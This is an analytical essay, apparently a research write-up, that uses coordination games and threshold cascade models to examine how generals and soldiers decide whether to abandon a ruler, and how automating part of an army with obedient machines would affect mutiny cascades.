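| **A passes the order on** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both generals would rather see the ruler go, since each then gets 3 instead of 2. But if A is sure that B will pass the order on, A does better to pass it on too, and the same is true for B. The ruler can therefore survive even though neither general wants it. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does.

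Suppose A thinks B will pass the order on with probability p. Passing it on is then worth 2p to A on average, and holding back is worth 3(1 − p). Passing it on is better only if 2p > 3(1 − p), or p is above 60%. A rumour that lowered A's estimate from 65% to 55% would reverse A's decision, even if A's opinion of the ruler and the crowd stayed the same.

Because either outcome can sustain itself, we can't tell from the table alone which one the generals will reach. Economists often handle this with a "global game", in which each player has a slightly different and imprecise report of how strong the regime is. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) estimates such a model for coups, using data from many countries. It separates how much people want a coup from how strong the regime is and how good their information is.

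A general whose report puts the ruler exactly on the borderline cannot tell whether the other general's report is better or worse, so the chance that the other will pass the order on looks about even. At even odds, passing it on yields 1 on average and holding back yields 1.5, so the general holds back. With these payoffs, the ruler can count on the generals in doubtful moments only if they gain more from the ruler's survival than from the ruler's fall.

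The mathematics of coups is close to Granovetter's threshold model. *Power lies trembling*, a review essay on coups and social behaviour, represents support for a coup as an S-shaped threshold curve, so steep in the middle that the only stable results are those in which everyone backs the same side. But the actors are different. Two generals who can each move half an army are very different from a hundred captains of equal weight. In the mathematical model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and numbers alone add nothing.

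### Coups as contests over expectations

The fullest study of commanders in this position is Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which covers 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that officers join the side they expect the others to join. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger side, or a kind of election, won by the more popular side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they thought about their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers.

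Plotters therefore try to convince officers that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". They often seize a radio station, and their broadcasts are most effective when they claim that almost everybody in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. These claims work even on officers who don't believe them, as long as they expect other officers to.

This helps to explain how about ten soldiers could take power in Ghana in 1981. Before their leader, Jerry Rawlings, acted, the government had made itself look weak by broadcasting warnings about him and pleading with people not to cooperate. According to *Power lies trembling*, soldiers who heard the rumours had no idea how many people supported the coup, and the easiest thing to do was stand aside.

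An earlier Ghanaian coup depended even less on the ranks. By 1978 nearly all the senior military leaders wanted President Acheampong gone, but it would have looked suspicious for them all to meet without him. Acheampong then sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office. No company had to refuse an order for Acheampong to lose the army, so more obedient companies would not have helped him.

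Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking or junior officers. He attributes this to generals' connections, which let them control what others hear and believe. This is some of the best quantitative evidence that rank matters, but Capozza gives a reason to be careful with success rates. Plotters choose when to strike, and they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. A low success rate may therefore mean that a group was willing to accept worse odds.

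Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana and that the theory leaves too little room for ideology. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt, and some undecided officers were considering joining them. The emperor, whom officers regarded as divine, then ordered the army to suppress the revolt, and over the next days the rebels' own soldiers deserted. Ideology clearly mattered, but the order also showed every officer which side the others would take, so Singh's theory can explain the reversal too.

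The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for Singh to explain. The plotters seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. With so many channels available, plotters and rulers can no longer count on controlling what officers believe.

### Why generals abandon a ruler

During an uprising, officers can wait before choosing a side. In a study of six Arab uprisings, Barany (2011) describes an army's choice as backing the regime, supporting its opponents or staying neutral "until the dust settles". If the police have already failed, the ruler may fall while the army waits.

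Siding with the expected winner, or bandwagoning, explains much of this waiting. In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, Nepstad (2013) identifies ten factors that affect military defection and gives most weight to the benefits troops receive from the regime and whether they believe it is fragile. Even the most underprivileged troops are unlikely to defect if they think the state can withstand the uprising. They judge this partly by what foreign governments do. In slides on the same subject, Nepstad (2016) adds that troops are unlikely to defect if foreign soldiers arrive to reinforce the regime.

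Units may therefore turn against a ruler together because they have all heard that an ally has withdrawn its support, much as the people in Weber's example all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain. Bandwagoning can also drive a cascade, but some refusals reveal much more than others. A chief of staff who announces that the army will not fire largely settles whether the ruler will win, whereas a company that stays in its barracks shows only that one captain is no longer willing to obey.

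How a ruler governs affects how many generals are ready to defect. Terence Lee's *Defect or defend* (2015) compares the successful uprisings in the Philippines and Indonesia with the failed ones in China and Burma, and argues that militaries are more likely to defect under personal rule than in regimes with institutions for sharing power. The reason may be that a ruler who promotes favourites leaves other senior officers with a grudge, and a mass protest gives them an opportunity to act on it. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

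Generals also consider what will happen to the army if the ruler falls. In 2022 Jack Paine argued that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler. A new government still needs an army, and officers who can run one can expect to keep their jobs. This is why the two-commander table assigns a value of 3 to both generals holding back.

The record of past uprisings fits this fairly well. Croissant and colleagues found that in about half of the cases where an army shifted its loyalty and a democratic transition followed (seven countries), the military secured significant privileges for itself. Generals who expect a new government to put them on trial have a reason to fight. Of the 25 armies in the study with troubling human-rights records, 14 tried to repress the protests, compared with 5 of the other 15. But Argentina's generals gave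 up power in 1982 despite their "dirty war", and Poland's army shot demonstrators in 1956 though it had no history of large-scale abuses.

### Evidence that rank matters

Albrecht and Ohl, who did fieldwork on the uprisings in Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, treat an army as a chain of people who give orders to others whose interests differ from their own. Anyone in the chain can stay loyal, leave or resist, but rank affects how realistic each choice is. Senior officers weigh whether the regime will survive. Ordinary soldiers may want to leave but have no chance to. A private's obedience may therefore reveal very little about their loyalty, and anyone estimating a threshold from behaviour would confuse reluctance to defect with lack of opportunity.

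The order of events in Syria supports this account. Croissant and colleagues report that President Assad successfully ordered elite units to attack protesters in 2011 and that a significant number of troops deserted later. The desertions weakened the army, but its leaders had already chosen repression, and Assad was still in office a year later.

In *The “dictator’s endgame”*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer examined what army leaders had at stake in three crises. Burma's army cracked down in 1988, Sudan's staged a coup in 1985, and East Germany's stayed in its barracks in 1989. They concluded that an army defends a dictator when its leaders' physical safety and income depend on the dictator staying in office. According to GIGA, the German institute that hosted the research, dictators fell when they could not credibly promise their generals rewards or threaten them with severe enough punishment.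 Both become harder as a crisis worsens, because a ruler who may soon lose power may not be able to deliver either.

Their larger set of 40 endgames also suggests that commanders decide. In military regimes, where the generals themselves governed, the army used large-scale violence in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 5 of 14 in party dictatorships and 3 of 12 in regimes built around one person. There is no obvious reason why ordinary soldiers would be so much more willing to shoot under a military government, though some of these armies may have had more practice at repression.

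If sympathy among the ranks decided the outcome, armies should defect much more often when the protesters resemble the soldiers. The movement was diverse and not too different from the military in 19 of the 21 cases where the army shifted its loyalty or staged a coup, but also in 15 of the 19 cases of repression. The comparison is rough, since only six movements did not fit that description, and soldiers may care about resemblances that a broad label misses. It still suggests that a crowd's resemblance to the soldiers is not enough to make an army defect.

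*Dictators' endgames* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer-Engler, 2024) extended the analysis of leaders' calculations to all 40 cases. Such studies assume that an army usually acts as one body and that the people at the top have the most influence over what it does. They can therefore show which of the generals' interests are associated with which outcomes, but not whether the same generals would have chosen differently if their soldiers had been more obedient.

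### What cascade models leave out

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the writer Tom Slee made a related criticism of cascade models in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012). He argued that when scholars represent a society as a network of individuals who respond to one another, they treat organisations and institutions as marginal before looking at any evidence. Identity, symbols and trust also tend to be left out because they are hard to simulate. A model can then reproduce a sudden collapse without showing that a cascade caused it.

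Slee was writing about civilians, but simple threshold models leave out even more organisation when applied to an army, where a whole division may follow its general. Modellers can include commanders by treating a general who controls ten companies as one actor with a weight of ten. Slee's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the simplest models, but a much weaker reason to abandon thresholds altogether.

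Slee also doubted the assumption that there is safety in numbers. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, because a government can ignore a small protest but has to respond to a large one. Similarly, a ruler might quietly transfer one reluctant company but send tanks against twenty. Captains who expected this would not think refusing became safer as more companies refused.

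The objection is weaker for soldiers than for civilians, however, because each company that refuses leaves the ruler with one fewer to punish the others, whereas a protester who joins a crowd takes no soldier away from the government. Machines that obeyed the ruler would reduce this difference, since the ruler could still use them to punish people no matter how many soldiers refused.

### Generals who doubt their own soldiers

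The strongest evidence against a purely top-down account comes from generals who held back because they doubted their soldiers would obey. Orbach notes that the leaders of the 1991 coup in Moscow cancelled their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would refuse. Croissant and colleagues suggest that generals facing a broad, peaceful movement may worry that discipline will collapse if they order violence. This would damage the institution that, Paine argues, gives them a future after the ruler is gone.

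A general's fear that troops will refuse orders can have the same effect as a cascade of refusals, even if no unit has refused yet. The historical record will then contain the general's decision and no refusals, just as it would if the soldiers had not influenced the decision. To distinguish the two cases, historians need evidence of what the generals said about their troops at the time.

The two-commander table can include this fear. Suppose A is 90% sure that B will pass the order on and thinks each general's troops will independently obey with probability q. A general whose troops refuse the order gets 0. If A passes the order on, A gets 2 only if B does the same and both forces obey, so the expected value is 2 × 0.9 × q². Holding back gives A 3 unless B's troops go out, so its expected value is 3(1 − 0.9q).

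If the troops are certain to obey, passing the order on is worth 1.8 and holding back 0.3, so A passes it on. If the probability that they obey, q, is 70%, passing it on is worth 0.88 and holding back 1.11, so A keeps the troops in barracks even though they would probably have obeyed. A passes the order on only if q is above about 74%.

Soldiers' loyalty can also limit generals who want to remove a ruler. Both the plotters against Hitler in July 1944 and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler was alive. Orbach writes that the conspiracy crumbled once it became clear that Hitler had survived, even though its leaders kept telling other officers that the whole army supported them.

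Sometimes soldiers overturn a decision their commanders have already made. The endgame studies count Venezuela in 1958 as a case of repression because parts of the armed forces cracked down violently on the uprising. But discontented soldiers then mutinied and defected, so President Marcos Pérez Jiménez lost the loyalty of much of the military and fled the country. The army was already deeply divided into factions, which may have made it easier for soldiers to break away than in a more united force.

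### What automating the ranks would change

If generals decide, a machine company has the threshold of whoever can order it into the street, rather than the 100% threshold it has in the simplest model. Suppose the two generals' troops are all machines that never disobey, but A thinks there is only a 30% chance that B will pass the order on. Passing it on is then worth 0.6 to A and holding back is worth 2.1, so A holds back and the ruler falls even though the troops would have obeyed.

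Automation matters much more to a general who is willing to act but afraid of being disobeyed. In the example with a 90% chance that B passes the order on, raising q from 70% to 80% makes giving the order worth 1.15 to A and holding back worth 0.84, so A gives it. A small automated share might be enough to produce this change if, for instance, the machines went in first, so that the order no longer depended on the most reluctant company. The machines would affect the outcome earlier than in the cascade model, when the general decides whether to give the order, and perhaps without ever confronting mutinous soldiers.

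Obedient machines could also make it harder for a general to put off taking sides. With human troops, a general can pass on an order to clear protesters and let tired soldiers carry it out slowly, which leaves both the ruler and the protesters unsure where the general stands. Machines would carry out the order without delay, so the general would have to either send them or openly hold them back. A general forced to choose might side with the ruler, but might also abandon the ruler earlier.

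If Paine's argument about human armies extends to automated forces, a new government that wanted to keep the machines would also want the officers who know how to run them. Those officers would then have even less reason to fight for the old government. This would not hold if the new government could easily find other people to run the machines or intended to put the officers on trial.

A ruler could try to bypass the generals by commanding the machines directly. If these machines replaced B's half of the army, A would know that half of the force was certain to act, and with the payoffs in the table A would pass the order on. Half an army is a large share, but if Capozza is right that weight comes from arms, command and proximity, a much smaller force stationed near the palace might influence the generals more than many machines under their own command in the provinces.

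## What changes when the units most likely to refuse are replaced

The obvious choice for a ruler who can automate only part of an army is to replace the companies most likely to refuse, since a cascade needs early movers. Removing them could help the ruler even if the machines had no influence on anyone who stayed. To isolate that effect, suppose captains judge how far refusal has spread by looking only at human companies (the human-only count). If 80 human companies remain and eight have refused, every captain thinks 10% have refused, however many machines are still obeying.

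### Replacing companies at random

If the ruler replaces a randomly chosen tenth of the army's companies with machines, the replaced companies will include about a tenth of those with low thresholds and a tenth of those with high thresholds. The mix among the remaining human companies stays the same, and so does F(x), the share of them with thresholds of x or less. Because F determines every round of the cascade, refusal spreads to the same share of the human companies as before, although the machines obey.

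This holds only if captains decide by the share of companies that have refused. Granovetter noted that thresholds can be shares or absolute numbers and that the mathematics is the same, but his groups always had 100 members, so the two were equivalent. If a captain waits for 20 other companies to refuse, whatever the size of the army, that threshold is harder to reach when fewer human companies remain. Luck also matters in a small army, because random replacement can remove a company that the chain needed.

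### Replacing the companies with the lowest thresholds

In a hypothetical army of 1,000 companies, the share of companies with thresholds at or below x is F(x) = √x. A tenth of the companies have thresholds of 1% or less, a fifth have thresholds of 4% or less, and half have thresholds of 25% or less. At every stage, more companies are willing to refuse than have already refused, so any initial refusal spreads to the whole army. Fontanari studied the family of curves that includes this one and called such populations "volatile".

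Now suppose the ruler knows every threshold and automates the share a of companies with the lowest ones. Since √x equals a when x is a², this removes every threshold up to a². Among the humans who remain, the share with thresholds of x or less is

G(x) = (√x − a)/(1 − a) for x above a², and zero below it.

Nobody will follow a spark smaller than a². To see what a larger one does, let s be the share of human companies that refuse for reasons of their own and keep refusing. Fontanari and Bianca Ishikawa give the rule for a cascade with a spark of this kind:

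r(t+1) = s + (1 − s)G(r(t)).

If the ruler has automated 20% of the army, a spark of 3% stays at 3%. A spark of 5% grows to 8% in the next round, then to 14%, 26% and 42%, and so on until every human company has refused. Let a be the automated share of the army and r the share of human companies refusing in the present round. With a spark of exactly a², r grows in the next round by (1 − √r)(√r − a), which is positive for every r between a² and 1. Any spark larger than a² therefore spreads to all the remaining humans.

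Replacing the units most likely to refuse means that a cascade needs a larger spark to start, but it does not make the cascade smaller once it starts. A ruler who has automated 30% of this army is safe from a spark of 8%, but loses all 700 human companies to a spark of 10%.

The size of the benefit depends on the army. Ishikawa and Fontanari also examined a bell-shaped set of thresholds centred on 50%, with F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Few companies in such an army would refuse early, so a cascade needs a spark of more than a ninth of the army even without machines. A smaller spark ends with at most a quarter of the companies refusing, and a larger one carries everyone. Applying the same removal to both armies gives these minimum sparks, as shares of the human companies:

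| Share automated, lowest thresholds first | Army with F(x) = √x | Army with bell-shaped thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | any spark | 11% |
| 10% | 1% (9 of 900 companies) | 20% (180 of 900) |
| 20% | 4% (32 of 800) | 29% (230 of 800) |
| 30% | 9% (63 of 700) | 36% (254 of 700) |

Automating the first 10% of the force helps the ruler of the bell-shaped army, who was already fairly safe, much more than the ruler of the disloyal army, who gains very little.

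Whether even 4% is hard to reach depends on why the first companies refuse. Suppose each human company in the disloyal army has a 1% chance of refusing on a given day for some private reason. With 10% of the army automated, about nine of the 900 human companies will refuse on an average day, so the chance that enough refuse to start a cascade is roughly even. With 20% automated, the average is eight and the cascade needs 32, which would happen less than once in a billion days. But a massacre on the main square could give 32 companies the same reason to refuse on the same afternoon, and the cascade would then start despite the ruler's extra machines.

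The size of the spark needed also depends on whether the first refusers hold out. If they go back to following their own thresholds after one round, the spark has to exceed (a/(1 − a))². In the disloyal army, this means more than 1.2% with a tenth of the companies automated, 6% with a fifth and 18% with 30%. Once the ruler has automated half, no spark smaller than the whole human army will last. The same machines therefore protect a ruler considerably better if he can talk or frighten the first companies back to duty within hours.

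### Why one machine is enough in Granovetter's example

Granovetter's threshold model can be applied to 100 companies of soldiers, each of which refuses orders once a certain number of other companies have refused. His example uses thresholds from 0 to 99, one for each company. If the company with threshold 0 is replaced by machines that always obey, no company refuses, because the others are all waiting for someone else to go first. If the company with threshold 40 is replaced instead, refusals stop at 40 companies, because the next company would need to see 41.

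The reason is that this army has no spare companies. Its thresholds are evenly spread, so their smooth curve is F(x) = x, the 45-degree line. When 40 companies have refused, exactly one more is ready to join, and if that company is missing, no other can take its place. In the army with F(x) = √x, 20% of the companies are ready by the time 4% have refused, so the cascade can continue even if many of them are missing.

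Fontanari gives the exact requirement for finite populations. When the companies other than the instigator are ranked from lowest threshold to highest, the j-th company must have a threshold of at most j/N, where N is the number of companies in the army, because j companies have already refused when its turn comes. The chain stops at the first company that doesn't meet this condition. In Granovetter's line, the j-th threshold is always exactly j/N.

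Automating the first k companies to refuse leaves each later company with k fewer refusals ahead of it. In the disloyal army of 1,000, the 201st company has a threshold of about 4%, and its turn used to come when 20% of the army had refused, five times what it needed. Once the ruler has automated the 200 companies ahead of it, it is first in the sequence, but it still won't refuse until 32 of the 800 human companies have. After those 32 have refused and another 100 have followed, the next company needs about 9%, and more than 16% are already refusing. Removing the early movers therefore makes the cascade harder to start but hardly affects it later, which is why it doesn't change the cascade's final size.

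This step-by-step order still matters in a very large population, because the earliest steps involve only a few members however large the population is, so a bottleneck there does not go away. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* corrects Fontanari's earlier conclusion that the order stops mattering at that scale.

The same work shows how unusual Granovetter's perfect line is. If an army has one instigator and the other 99 companies have thresholds drawn uniformly at random, the exact formula gives only a 1% chance that all 100 refuse. On average, about 12 or 13 do. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Granovetter's example that one well-placed machine could save a real ruler.

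Even in that example, automating the instigator gives the ruler only fragile protection. Suppose the company with threshold 50 happens to refuse because of something its captain saw in the street. The companies with thresholds 1 to 49 then follow one after another. The chain stops at 50 refusals, half the army, because the next company needs 51.

### When soldiers do not follow their thresholds exactly

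All of this assumes that a company with a threshold of 10% never joins at 9% participation and always joins at 10%. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced that fixed cutoff with a probability. In their simulations, a person with a threshold of 25% joins half the time when 25% of the group are taking part, about 12% of the time when 15% are, and less than 1% of the time when nobody is. People can also drop out after joining.

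The first test removed one person at random from Granovetter's line. With no other randomness, the cascade stopped at the gap, so anywhere from nobody to nearly everybody could join. Adding randomness left the average at about half the group but brought individual outcomes closer to that average.

The effect was much larger with Granovetter's bell-shaped thresholds, at the spread where his cascades suddenly jump in size. In groups of 100, only about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when thresholds were sharp, but all of them did within 25 rounds when there was a little randomness. Somebody would join slightly before their threshold was met, which carried the chain over a gap in the thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko also found that randomness could start cascades in groups with too few instigators, which they call "spontaneous instigation". Randomness never stopped a cascade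 that would otherwise have succeeded.

A ruler who has replaced the early movers has created this kind of group, with many potential followers and nobody to go first. The finding is therefore evidence against the strategy, especially in a large force. Randomness led everyone to join within ten rounds in groups of 1,000, but it made little difference in groups of ten. A garrison of ten battalions that each decide as a block might stall at a gap that a hundred independent companies would soon cross.

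Real rulers have an advantage that the simulation leaves out, because they can punish early refusals. In the simulation, someone who joins too early faces no penalty and can try again in the next round, but a real company that refuses alone may be disarmed the same day, before any other company refuses. Early refusals then help one another only if they happen close together, and how often that happens depends on how quickly the ruler can punish them.

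### Whether a ruler can find the early movers

The calculation assumed that the ruler knew every threshold exactly. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives a reason to doubt that any ruler does. People who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A government can therefore look secure and then lose its support after a small event makes the opposition seem slightly larger.

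Kuran's theory is about citizens, but soldiers have even stronger reasons to hide what they think, since they live under military discipline and among people who may report them. A company with a threshold of zero may reveal itself by refusing some earlier order. But until somebody else refuses, a company with a threshold of 2% obeys every order, just as one with a threshold of 90% does. So the ruler may be able to identify the instigators from their records, but not the companies that would follow them. In the disloyal army, the spark rises to 4% only if both are removed.

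Suppose the ruler wants to automate the 200 companies with the lowest thresholds but uses a faulty list and replaces some more loyal companies instead. If the list misses 20 of the 200 at random, the spark needed to make all the human companies refuse falls from 4% to about 1.5%. If it misses more than 32, any spark is enough again, because 32 companies are 4% of the 800 that remain human, and the missed companies can bring refusal up to the level at which the others begin to join. The ruler therefore has to find at least 84% of the early movers to gain anything. Informers or software might identify that many, but officers' reports on their own men probably would not.

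If soldiers' thresholds for refusing orders follow a bell curve, failing to replace one unreliable company is less likely to start a cascade. That company has a higher threshold, and fewer units have thresholds close enough to its own to follow it. But a ruler who cannot observe thresholds also cannot tell whether they are distributed this way.

Thresholds alone may not show which units to replace. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) models how harmful conduct spreads through an institution such as a police department when some members influence a colleague more than others do. The same mathematics can describe refusals. An institution can withstand any shock to k of its members if, for every member, the k strongest influences from colleagues add up to less than that member's threshold. When everyone has equal influence, whether this condition holds depends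 on the lowest remaining threshold, as in the calculation above. When influence is unequal, a company with a high threshold can be the weak point because its captain trusts one other captain completely, and a ruler who ranked companies by loyalty alone would leave it in place.

Harris and Topaz also consider repairing an institution without replacing anyone, by weakening its members' influence on one another. For example, a ruler could keep companies in separate barracks. But an institution needs its members to respond to one another to function, and Harris and Topaz show that this requirement can be incompatible with protecting the most exposed members. Companies that ignore one another would be hard to draw into a cascade, but also hard to use together in a large city.

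### How replacement might change the soldiers who remain

The calculation also assumed that every remaining threshold would stay fixed, which is unlikely. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) showed in an online experiment that thresholds move easily. Each of 399 participants chose between a sure 100 points and a draw from an urn that paid 300 points for a blue ball and nothing for an orange one. They made this choice separately for the cases in which none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had chosen to draw.

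When participants could see that 90% of the balls were blue, those willing to draw needed an average of 0.3 peers to draw before them. When only half were blue, they needed 1.8. Hiding the colour of half the balls in the more attractive urn raised the average from 0.3 to 1.6 and the share of people whose choice depended on their peers from 14% to 58%. The same people's thresholds varied widely with what they stood to gain and how sure they were of it.

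The participants in the experiment played for points, whereas soldiers who refuse may be shot, so the numbers do not transfer to soldiers, though the direction of the effect probably does. If machines leave soldiers less certain what will happen to those who refuse, more companies may wait to see what others do. This would help the ruler by raising the lowest thresholds, but companies that would otherwise have obeyed without hesitation might now refuse if enough others did. A cascade would be harder to start but might spread further once it started.

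Replacement could also lower the thresholds of the soldiers who remain. Soldiers who watch the ruler dismiss a fifth of the army may expect to be next, and so have less to lose by refusing. In the disloyal army with 20% automated, halving every remaining threshold would halve the spark needed, from 4% to 2%. If resentment turned slightly more than 4% of the remaining companies into instigators, they would be enough to bring down the ruler without any outside event. The dismissed soldiers might also be in the crowd, shouting to men they used to serve with.

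A ruler could try to prevent resentment among the remaining soldiers by spending part of the saved wages on them, or by retiring companies slowly under a neutral pretext. Replacing every company from one region or with one kind of grievance would be efficient, but others from that region or with that grievance would learn that the ruler distrusts them. No study seems to have measured how soldiers' willingness to refuse changes when machines replace their comrades, so it is unclear whether their resentment would outweigh their caution about refusing.

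### What would reveal real thresholds

Lazzaro and colleagues explain that ordinary records cannot settle these questions because each person faces the choice at only one level of participation. The records don't show what that person would have done at other levels. If a company refuses after 12 others have, its threshold may be 12, or it may be three and the company received no order until 12 had already refused.

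Repeated orders narrow down the company's threshold. If the company obeyed an order in the morning, when its captain knew of five refusals, and refused a similar one in the afternoon, when the captain knew of 12, its threshold probably lies between six and 12. Historians would need the time of each order, what the captain had heard by then, and some evidence that no other event, such as a massacre or the ruler's flight, had intervened. Radio logs and court-martial files might contain all of this for a few garrisons. The best cases would be those in which an accident, such as a cut telephone line, delayed news of the refusals to one company but not to a similar one.

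Researchers could also adapt Lazzaro and colleagues' method into an anonymous survey asking officers whether they would carry out an order if none, a tenth, a quarter or half of the other companies had refused. Former officers in exile could answer with less fear than serving ones, though they are unlikely to be typical. The answers would show how many thresholds lie near zero and whether there are gaps above them. If the curve of answers ran close to the 45-degree line, replacing a handful of companies could matter a great deal. If it rose steeply from zero, as √x does, a ruler would have to replace a large part of the army and choose almost all of those units correctly.

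## Whether soldiers would count machines as loyal comrades

Suppose 200 of an army's 1,000 companies are machines, and a captain hears that 80 human companies have refused orders. That is 10% of the human companies, but only 8% of the whole force if the captain counts every machine company as one that has stayed loyal. Refusal then looks less widespread than it is among humans, and a cascade may stop before it reaches everyone who could join it.

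### How much counting the machines would shrink a cascade

In the disloyal army, where F(x) = √x, suppose the ruler automates the share a of companies with the lowest thresholds. Let r be the share of the whole force that is refusing, and s the share of human companies that refuse for reasons of their own and keep refusing. As before, G(r) = (√r − a)/(1 − a) is the share of human companies with thresholds of r or less. The next round is

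r(t+1) = (1 − a)[s + (1 − s)G(r(t))].

Nobody follows a spark smaller than a² of the whole force. With a spark just above that size, the cascade ends where

r − a² = (1 − a²/(1 − a))(√r − a).

The left side equals (√r − a)(√r + a). Dividing both sides by √r − a gives √r = (1 − 2a)/(1 − a), so the final share is ((1 − 2a)/(1 − a))². That is 79% of the force if the ruler has automated 10%, 56% at 20% and 33% at 30%. Once about 38% of the force is automated, such a spark no longer spreads, because each extra refusal leads to less than one more.

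The ruler can get much of this benefit without knowing anyone's threshold. If the machines replace companies at random, the cascade stops where r = (1 − a)√r, when (1 − a)² of the force is refusing. The table gives the share of the whole force that ends up refusing after a spark just large enough to spread.

| Share automated | Human-only count | Whole-force count, random replacement | Whole-force count, lowest thresholds first |
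|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 56% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 33% |

With 10% of the force automated, the ruler is in serious trouble whether or not the captains count machines as loyal comrades. Even in the best case, only 110 of the 900 human companies still obey. With 30% automated, 373 of the 700 human companies do, and together with the machines they make up two thirds of the force.

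The result is very different in an army where 5% of companies are instigators and the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Without machines, everyone eventually refuses. If the ruler automates 10% of the companies at random and captains count the machines, the cascade stops at 31% of the force. Automation reduces the average number of further refusals that each refusal directly causes from 0.95 to 0.855, so the cascade multiplies the instigators by only about seven instead of 20.

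Both armies are invented, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what a real force would do. The outcome depends on how far F lies above the 45-degree line. Automating a random tenth of the force stops a cascade at the first point where F(r) is no more than about 11% larger than r. In the balanced army, this happens when 31% of the force has refused. In the disloyal army, F(r) is still twice r when a quarter of the force has refused, so automating a tenth is not enough to stop the cascade early.

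Captains may also count a machine as only part of a loyal company. The next table varies how many loyal companies captains count each machine as, and shows the share of human companies that end up refusing when the ruler has automated a random 10% of companies.

| Loyal companies each machine counts as | Balanced army | Disloyal army |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% |
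| 1 | 34% | 90% |
| 2 | 22% | 82% |

In the balanced army, giving each machine a weight of even a tenth keeps 17% of the human companies obedient. In the disloyal army, more than four fifths of the human companies would still refuse even if captains counted each machine double.

### Published models with members who never join

The closest published match to the whole-force count is a model of how innovations spread, from *Kinetics of social contagion* (Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2015). Each person in a network adopts something new once a given fraction of their contacts have. Some people are immune and never adopt, but their contacts still count them, which makes the threshold harder to reach. A single adopter can set off a large cascade in fewer networks as the number of immune people rises. If people have four contacts on average and a threshold of 20%, the paper's formula implies that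 such cascades remain possible until about 42% of the network is immune.

Ruan and colleagues also let people adopt spontaneously at a low, constant rate. Everyone who was not immune then eventually adopted, regardless of how many people were immune. In simulations with seven contacts on average, adoption still spread in fast cascades until roughly 70% of the network was immune, and above that it spread slowly through spontaneous adoption. A long uprising could likewise produce new spontaneous defections every day, in which case machines would delay the cascade more than they reduced it. But adopters in this model never change their minds, while a company that refuses orders may return to duty within days.

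*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* extends Granovetter's own equation to include people who never act. Its refined model shows hysteresis, meaning that a change can persist after the conditions that produced it have gone. The army with bell-shaped thresholds, F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, shows why this matters to a ruler. Suppose the first refusers go back to following their thresholds after one round. Refusal then sustains itself once it passes half the force, or two thirds if a random 10% has already been automated. But if the ruler waits until every company has refused before replacing that 10%, refusal falls only to 83% of the force and stays there.

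If the ruler automates more than a ninth of this army, no level of refusal can sustain itself. So a small automated share could be enough to keep refusal from lasting in an army that was already fairly loyal, provided that captains count the machines and companies that have refused are free to return.

### Committed minorities that overturn a convention

Separate research on committed agents, or zealots, who never change their behaviour whatever others do, appears to support the small-share view much more directly. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* adds one zealot to the "voter model", in which people repeatedly copy a randomly chosen neighbour. When the voters stand in a line or on a flat grid, the zealot eventually wins over everyone, though extremely slowly on a grid. In three dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance and most voters remain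 unconvinced.

*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) models people who meet in random groups of three and adopt the majority view of their group. In the model, if more than about 17% of the population never gives up one opinion and everyone else can be swayed, that opinion always wins, however few other supporters it starts with.

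Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found a tipping point when the committed minority makes up about 10% of the population. In their model, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a listener. A listener who does not already hold that opinion adds it to their own and can hold both for a while. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion. Below the tipping point, the time the minority needs to convert everyone grows exponentially with population size. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically, so conversion is fast even in a very large population.

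The best-known experiment on people found a higher figure. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. Each player earned ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the experimenters then began using a different name and never gave it up.

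In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most players switched. In one pair of trials, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past rounds people remember and how much they like each convention. If people valued the new convention twice as much as the old one, fewer than 10% could establish it.

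The 10% to 25% range is a better guide to how many determined mutineers it would take to turn an obedient army than to how much of the force a ruler would need to automate to keep it obedient. The committed people in Centola and colleagues' experiment, and in the models that produced the lower figures, were trying to overturn what everyone else was doing. In an army, obedience is the established convention, and loyal machines would be defending it.

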